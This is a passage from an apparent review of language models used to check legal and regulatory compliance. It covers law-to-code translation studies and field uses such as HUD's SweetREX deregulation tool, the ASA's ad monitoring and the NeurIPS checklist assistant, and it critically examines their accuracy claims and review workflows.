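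An operator can avoid this problem by running the solver twice, once assuming that a penalty is due and once assuming that none is. If neither assumption contradicts the formulas and facts, the verdict should be "cannot be determined".

Hsia and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.2% for the generated code, meaning that the model's first version passed a manual review in 75 of 87 cases. This figure measures translation, not verdicts on new cases. Since all 87 cases had ended in a penalty, the study cannot show how often the system would wrongly flag a compliant firm. The procedure also favours finding violations, because when the solver found none, the system had the model revise the formulas until one appeared. That works when a violation is known to have occurred, but in a new case nobody knows this in advance.

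The system's perfect score for restoring compliance is not independent evidence either, because Hsia and colleagues used the solver's own results as the answer key.

### Extracting the rules from the text

Before a model can translate a regulation, it has to find the rules among the definitions, cross-references and explanatory passages. *De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) automated this step for a US law on investment advisers, US health privacy rules and the EU AI Act. The system splits each document into sections, and a model records each section's definitions and rules in a form. The form has nine fields for each rule: action, object of the action, method, conditions, constraints, exceptions, penalties, purpose and original wording.

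The form resembles the component breakdown but has a separate field for exceptions, which can easily get lost when a requirement is split into purpose, action and conditions. It also includes the original wording, so a reviewer can check the other fields without searching the regulation.

A second model scores each extraction from 0 to 5 on 19 criteria. If the average for a stage is below 90% of the maximum, the first model receives the criticism and tries again, up to three times. The system keeps the highest-scoring version. It corrects definitions before rules, because a wrong definition would affect every rule that uses the term.

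With GPT-5-mini, the final scores on the investment adviser law averaged 4.99 for section details, 4.83 for definitions and 4.75 for rules. Rules also scored lowest with the other three models. These scores do not show that the extracted rules are correct, because Guliani and colleagues had no human answer key, and the model that gave the scores had also guided the corrections and determined which version the system kept.

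Averaging can also hide a serious error. Rules are scored on eight criteria, so a rule with seven scores of 5 and one of 1 reaches exactly 90% and passes. The low score could be for the type of rule, and recording a permission as an obligation would reverse some verdicts. Guliani and colleagues found that repairing whenever a single criterion scored low made no measurable difference to the final scores, but the same judge also gave those scores.

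In another test, a model answered 100 questions about the health privacy rules, using either De Jure's rules or those from an earlier method. A judge model preferred the answers based on De Jure's rules in 74% to 84% of comparisons, depending on how many rules the answering model received. Because the judge only compared answers, this result doesn't show how many were right.

### Errors in the translation

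When a program gives the verdict, a misreading of the law in its code affects every case that depends on it. Some errors in translating the law or the facts into code are easy to catch because the code does not run. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked models to calculate the tax due in 100 invented cases under simplified US tax law, either directly or by translating the law and the facts into a program. They counted code that did not run as a refusal to answer.

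| Model | Direct: right | Direct: wrong | Program: right | Program: wrong | Program: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| o3 | 56 | 44 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 26 | 38 | 10 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 52 | 39 | 31 | 30 |

The programs gave fewer wrong answers than the direct method for all four models, but mostly because many programs gave no answer. Only o3 also got more cases right with the program. When GPT-5's program ran, it was right 80% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-5's direct answers. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted GPT-5's answer only if the program and a direct calculation agreed, wrong answers fell to 6, but 48 cases went unanswered.

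Errors are harder to catch when the code runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three translations by a January 2024 model that ran and looked plausible but were wrong. The errors were found only while the paper was being prepared. The model also left out time limits unless prompted to include them. The paper recommends that people check each translation on cases with known answers. For the log requirement, these could include logs deleted after 23, 24 and 25 months.

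Kim and colleagues' checklists did not run at all unless GPT-5 checked its own code. But the researchers acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee that the code preserves the meaning of the law.

Some translation errors come from assumptions that a lawyer would make without stating them. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This forbids use for any purpose not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause does not say that it does. A solver reaches the conclusion only if the translation includes that assumption. The models sometimes left out necessary assumptions and sometimes invented ones with no basis in the text.

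With Claude Sonnet 4.6, translation and a solver gave the right answer for 74.5% of items, compared with 63.1% for direct answers. With the other four models, the solver was 6 to 23 percentage points less accurate than direct answers, partly because up to 29% of the programs were still unusable after three rounds of repair.

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to read the formulas and answer in place of the solver. All five models were more accurate this way than with the real solver, but they often gave a definite answer when the solver found that the formulas did not settle the question. Such an answer may be right, but the formulas do not prove it, so an operator who wants a proof has to run the solver.

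Different models can also translate the same provision in conflicting ways. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn ten EU provisions into trees of yes-or-no conditions. They compared 304 pairs of trees that had enough conditions in common. In about half of the pairs, the two trees gave different verdicts on at least one combination of facts.

One conflict concerns the AI Act's ban on systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. In a test case about a system for police forces, four translations of the ban into code prohibited the system and four allowed it. In the four that allowed it, a phrase about law enforcement is a separate exception, while in the others the exception applies only if the data was also lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same phrase, so checking the code more carefully would not settle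 the disagreement. Someone with authority over the policy has to choose a reading before the program applies it to every case.

Comparing translations can also reveal plain mistakes. For a provision on unfair contract terms, Kimi K2.5's translation required both of two conditions when either was enough, and other models' translations exposed the error. But Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 shared another mistake about the same provision, so comparing their translations could not reveal it. As with panels of judges, agreement between translations is weak evidence that they are correct when the models tend to make the same errors.

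### Facts that the program takes as given

Even a perfect translation of the law into code needs the facts of the case, which a language model usually extracts. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step by using tax rules that people had already coded, so the models only had to translate the facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

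| Questions | GPT-5, direct | GPT-5, program | Gemini 3 Pro, direct | Gemini 3 Pro, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | 80 | 83 | 81 | 88 |
| Yes or no, with arithmetic | 98 | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| The same, with changed numbers in the law and the cases | 73 | 95 | 75 | 98 |
| Yes or no, without arithmetic | 90 | 81 | 92 | 80 |

The program helped most when the numbers changed. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute the drop in the accuracy of direct answers partly to the models having seen the original cases in training. The changed questions may also be harder, because their false amounts differ from the right ones by only 1% to 5%. The program does the arithmetic exactly, so small differences do not make it less accurate.

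On questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, direct answers were better by 9 and 12 points. The program can use only the facts that the translation expresses in the terms of the coded rules, while a model that answers directly can use the original description.

The coded rules also supplied the answers used to grade the changed cases. If the people who wrote the rules had misread the tax law, the program would repeat the mistake and the test would count it as correct. The results therefore show how well models translate facts for a given program, but not whether the program encodes the law correctly.

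In Kim and colleagues' system, matching the facts of a case to the law mattered as much as coding the law. When they removed the step that turns each checklist item into questions about the case, recall on the Korean privacy cases fell by 37.9 percentage points, although the legal code had not changed. The program cannot distinguish a fact that is absent from the record from one the model failed to find. It does not count a missing fact as a violation, so it can miss a violation when the model fails to extract a fact. The program lists the questions it could not answer, so a person can look for the missing facts.

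Some facts already contain a legal judgment. Korean law requires an organisation to notify people of a data breach "without delay". One organisation notified them shortly after receiving the results of an investigation, but the police had reported the breach to it four months earlier. A program can count the days between two dates, but the verdict depends on which event the delay is counted from. Kim and colleagues' system took the police report as the starting point and found a violation, while GPT-5 on its own misjudged the case.

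Even the 24-month log requirement depends on such choices. A program that reads only the logs still in storage cannot detect a log that someone deleted after a month. If it requires the oldest log to be at least 24 months old, it will flag a system that has been running for only a year. To check the requirement properly, the program needs a record of when the company created and deleted each log, from a source the company cannot alter.

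## Reports from use in audit, government and peer review

In most reported uses, a person sees the model's verdict before anyone acts on it. How well this catches errors depends on which verdicts the person reads and how much work it takes to disagree with one.

### Financial audit

Auditors at the accounting firm PwC Germany use software that the firm developed with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS to find evidence in companies' financial reports. The first version, from 2019, ranks a report's passages by how well they match each accounting requirement. A later version uses a language model to help select the best five. An auditor then decides whether the passages satisfy the requirement.

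In 2023, Berger and colleagues proposed using a language model to check compliance too, partly because new EU rules on sustainability reporting would add to auditors' work. They tested prompts on labelled reports, and GPT-4 did no better on the English ones than a judge that rejects everything. The experiment did not involve live audits, so it doesn't show how auditors would handle the model's mistakes.

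Berger and colleagues want such a system to save time while "minimizing false negatives", but it is unclear which error they mean. Their abstract calls a correctly detected violation a "true negative", which would make a false negative a false alarm. But a missed violation is usually worse for auditors, because it can end up in a report that the firm has approved, whereas a false alarm only leads to some rereading. The ambiguity affects the design, since a judge needs to be more lenient to avoid false alarms but stricter to avoid missed violations.

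### Which regulations the law requires

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that the Trump administration set up in 2025, built and used a language-model tool to judge regulations against the statutes behind them and find those that the law no longer requires. Public Citizen's *WaPo* reproduces the opening of the Washington Post's July 2025 report on the tool. DOGE planned to run it on roughly 200,000 regulations and expected about 100,000 of them to be worth trimming, so it had a target before the tool had processed most of the text.

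The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was an early user of DOGE's AI tool. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, staff there used it to decide on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day.

The instructions for staff are in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of records the department released to the campaign group Democracy Forward. For each section of a regulation, the model received the text of the statutes the regulation cites as its authority and answered "YES" or "NO" to whether a statute requires the section. Staff responded in a spreadsheet.

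| Tool: required by statute? | Reviewer | Result | Explanation requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Agrees | Delete the section | None |
| No | Disagrees | Keep it, then look for parts to delete | 3–4 sentences |
| Yes | Agrees | Keep it, then look for parts to delete | None |
| Yes | Disagrees | Delete the section | 1 sentence |

Under the instructions, deletion is "the default case", and reviewers have to write more to overrule the tool when they want to keep a section than when they want to delete one. Busy reviewers therefore have a reason to let a doubtful deletion through. If they do, counting their objections would understate the tool's errors.

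The yes-or-no answer also combines several questions. A statute can permit a regulation without requiring it, so a section that is "not required" may still be lawful. The first four of the nine criteria in the instructions concern legal and constitutional authority, while others concern costs to private parties, obstacles to innovation and burdens on small businesses. Separate criteria count against a section for going beyond the statute and for merely restating it. A section with a sound legal basis could therefore fail on a policy judgment.

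The choice of reference text may also cause errors. The software fetched only the statutes that the published regulation cites, so a section that is based on another law could look unnecessary.

The known errors favoured deletion. One HUD employee told the Washington Post, as relayed by The Daily Beast, that the tool had wrongly classed language as outside the statute in a couple of places. Only a reviewer who knows the statute is likely to notice such a mistake. HUD said the tool was not meant to replace staff judgment, but declined to say how many regulations it was examining. There is no public count of how many of the 1,083 recommendations staff reversed, or of how often the tool wrongly classed language as within the statute.

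In August 2025, the White House budget office presented the tool, by then called SweetREX, on a video call, according to a WIRED report excerpted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. Democracy Forward reports that the office has also rolled out a SweetREX planning tool. SweetREX's effects are still unclear. A person familiar with the released records told the news site FedScoop in May 2026 that they do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* adds that HUD's public AI inventory does not list SweetREX.

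HUD has since planned a second checking tool, for grants. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) says the tool, due to start on 30 September 2026, would obtain the invoice or contract behind every payment from a grantee to a vendor. Irving Dennis, the department's acting finance chief, called a pilot with 10 grantees a "great success", but that is hard to interpret without a count of the payments the tool wrongly flagged or missed. It is also unclear whether the tool will judge payments itself or only gather documents for staff. In September, HUD's inventory did not list this tool either, although a source at the department said an update was under way.

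### Secret and public prompts

Organisations seldom disclose the prompts they use. HUD released SweetREX's nine criteria but withheld the prompt, which has more than 8,000 words according to the title of one slide. HUD also withheld everything on another slide except its title, "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". The missing wording could matter a great deal, since changing a single word of the prompt lowered GPT-4o's scores on *AIReg-Bench*.

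In July 2026, Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that HUD had withheld more than 100 documents about this work. The department withheld some of them by claiming that AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" fall under the exemption that protects officials' internal deliberations. Harper sees no legal precedent for that claim.

The prompts from two other DOGE projects did become public. In 2025, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The government then cancelled grants, and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and other organisations sued. The prompt was disclosed as evidence in the lawsuit. According to Fortune (2026), staff asked ChatGPT "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and told it to answer "Yes" or "No" with a brief explanation, in under 120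 characters.

This direct prompt asks for the verdict first. It does not define DEI, and the words "at all" set a very low bar. According to ACLS, DOGE used the resulting list instead of one the endowment's staff had drawn up, bypassing the people best placed to notice mistakes.

In 2026, a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. According to SDNY Blog, the court found that the government had discriminated by viewpoint through an "expressly ideological method of classification". A more accurate model would not have solved that problem, because the problem was in the question the model was given.

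The second public prompt comes from Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who built a DOGE tool to mark Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable", or suitable for cancellation. He published the full prompt, which let experts interviewed by ProPublica examine it. The prompt left important terms undefined, and the model read only the first pages of each contract. Lavingia acknowledged flaws but stressed that other people would vet the marked contracts before any final decision.

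### Advertising

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising on the industry's behalf, uses AI to choose which online ads its experts review. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects ads, picks out those on a particular topic, such as environmental claims, and flags possible breaches of the advertising rules. The experts then decide whether to act on the flagged ads. According to an ASA briefing note, the system uses machine learning and, increasingly, large language models.

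The published figures on the ASA's AI monitoring system mostly count what it found. Decision Marketing's *ASA AI tool kept tabs on 28m online ads in 12 months* reports that in 2024 the system identified 94% of the 33,903 ads that advertisers changed or withdrew. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that in 2025 the system processed about 60 million ads and led to 68 formal rulings, 23% of all published rulings.

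The 94% does not measure the system's recall. The ASA found the other 6%, about 2,000 ads, in other ways, and the system may never have scanned some of them. Neither group includes ads whose violations went unnoticed. Field reports rarely count missed violations because staff normally read only what the system flags.

Missed violations are especially hard to count when violations are rare. According to Gordons LLP's *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025), the ASA monitored 140,000 airline ads in April 2024 and found five that broke the rules. If the system had missed another five, staff would have to read about 28,000 unflagged ads to expect to find one.

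Public complaints would allow an easier check. The ASA resolved complaints about 25,397 ads in 2025. Whenever it upholds a complaint about an online ad, it could look up whether the system had scanned and passed that ad. The resulting estimate would cover only the kinds of ads that people complain about, but it would not depend on the system's own flags.

In a trial on nearly 6,000 alcohol-related ads from early 2025, the system flagged nearly half of the ads for alcohol-free products as possible breaches, according to The Spirits Business. That figure alone doesn't show whether the advertisers were careless or the model was too strict.

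### A checklist assistant for authors

The most thoroughly documented of these cases is an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS authors must answer 15 questions about their paper, such as whether it reports error bars, and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which let authors have GPT-4 check their answers before submitting.

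The software called the model separately for each question and gave it the author's answer and justification, the conference's guidelines and the paper. The model had to look for discrepancies, suggest improvements and finish with a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor ones or 0 for critical ones. Only the authors saw the results, and they decided what to do about them. Goldberg and colleagues published the prompt and the code.

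Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, some of them repeats. It marked at least 8 of the 15 answers as needing improvement on every submission, and 12 or more on over half of them. This is partly because the prompt included an instruction to use the score of 0 "sparingly", but the software displayed both 0 and 0.5 as "needs improvement", so one minor suggestion was enough to flag an answer. The prompt also included a request for suggestions, and in Jin and Chen's tests on program code, asking for a repair made LLM judges stricter.

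The survey after use drew 78 responses from 63 people. About 70% of these people found the assistant useful, and 70% planned to make changes because of it. The share who found it useful was about 20 percentage points below the share who had expected to, and enthusiasm for using such tools fell by about 23 points. Authors described specific changes in 35 responses. Most commonly, they planned to add detail or references to the checklist answers (14 responses). In six responses, they planned to add details about experiments, data or computing.

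In 52 responses, authors commented on problems:

| Problem | Responses |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 20 |
| Too strict | 14 |
| No room in the paper for the suggested changes | 5 |
| Too generic | 4 |
| Could not read figures or very long papers | 4 |
| Feedback changed although the paper had not | 3 |

Many of the complaints about accuracy came from authors who believed that their papers already contained what the model marked as missing. In one case, the model treated a thought experiment as a real one and flagged a lack of detail about the set-up. In another, it took a discussion of "interpretability" to mean that the research involved human subjects. It also raised issues outside the questions, such as reproducibility under the question about ethics. The software caused some omissions by cutting papers off after 15,000 words.

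These counts cannot be converted into an error rate because each response covers up to 15 verdicts and the survey had no question about which of them were wrong. The complaints also probably overrepresent false alarms, because authors easily recognise an unfair criticism but have little reason to question a "no concerns" mark. Finding missed violations would require checking the answers that the model passed.

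The survey may also give too favourable a picture, because two thirds of the submissions have no response. Goldberg and colleagues found that respondents and non-respondents had begun with similar expectations, but authors whom the assistant disappointed may still have been less likely to answer.

In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice. When they had changed neither their answer to a question nor their justification, the model gave the same verdict 81% of the time. Some of the other verdicts may have changed because the authors had revised the paper, and some by chance, because the model ran at a temperature of 1. Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could influence the assistant's verdicts, which would matter more if a conference used those verdicts to accept or reject papers.

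### Fines and unchecked outputs

Surveys of compliance teams cover more organisations, but in much less detail. *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain* (Hodge, 2026) reports that organisations are investing more in AI for compliance, although many doubt its accuracy. *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) cites a survey result from November 2026 that teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that make them.

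The association does not show that skipping checks causes fines, because a weak compliance department may both skip checks and break rules for unrelated reasons. Suppose half of all departments are weak, and 80% of the weak departments and 20% of the strong ones skip checks. Suppose regulators fine 30% of the weak departments and 3% of the strong ones. Then 24.6% of the departments that skip checks would report a fine, compared with 8.4% of those that check, a ratio of 2.9, even though checking has no effect in this example.

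A fine may date from before the company used AI, or concern something no AI system handled. A fine may also prompt a team to start checking, which would make checking look less effective than it is. A company could measure the value of checking more directly by having staff recheck a random sample of AI outputs, including items the AI passed, and record how many errors they find and what each would have cost.
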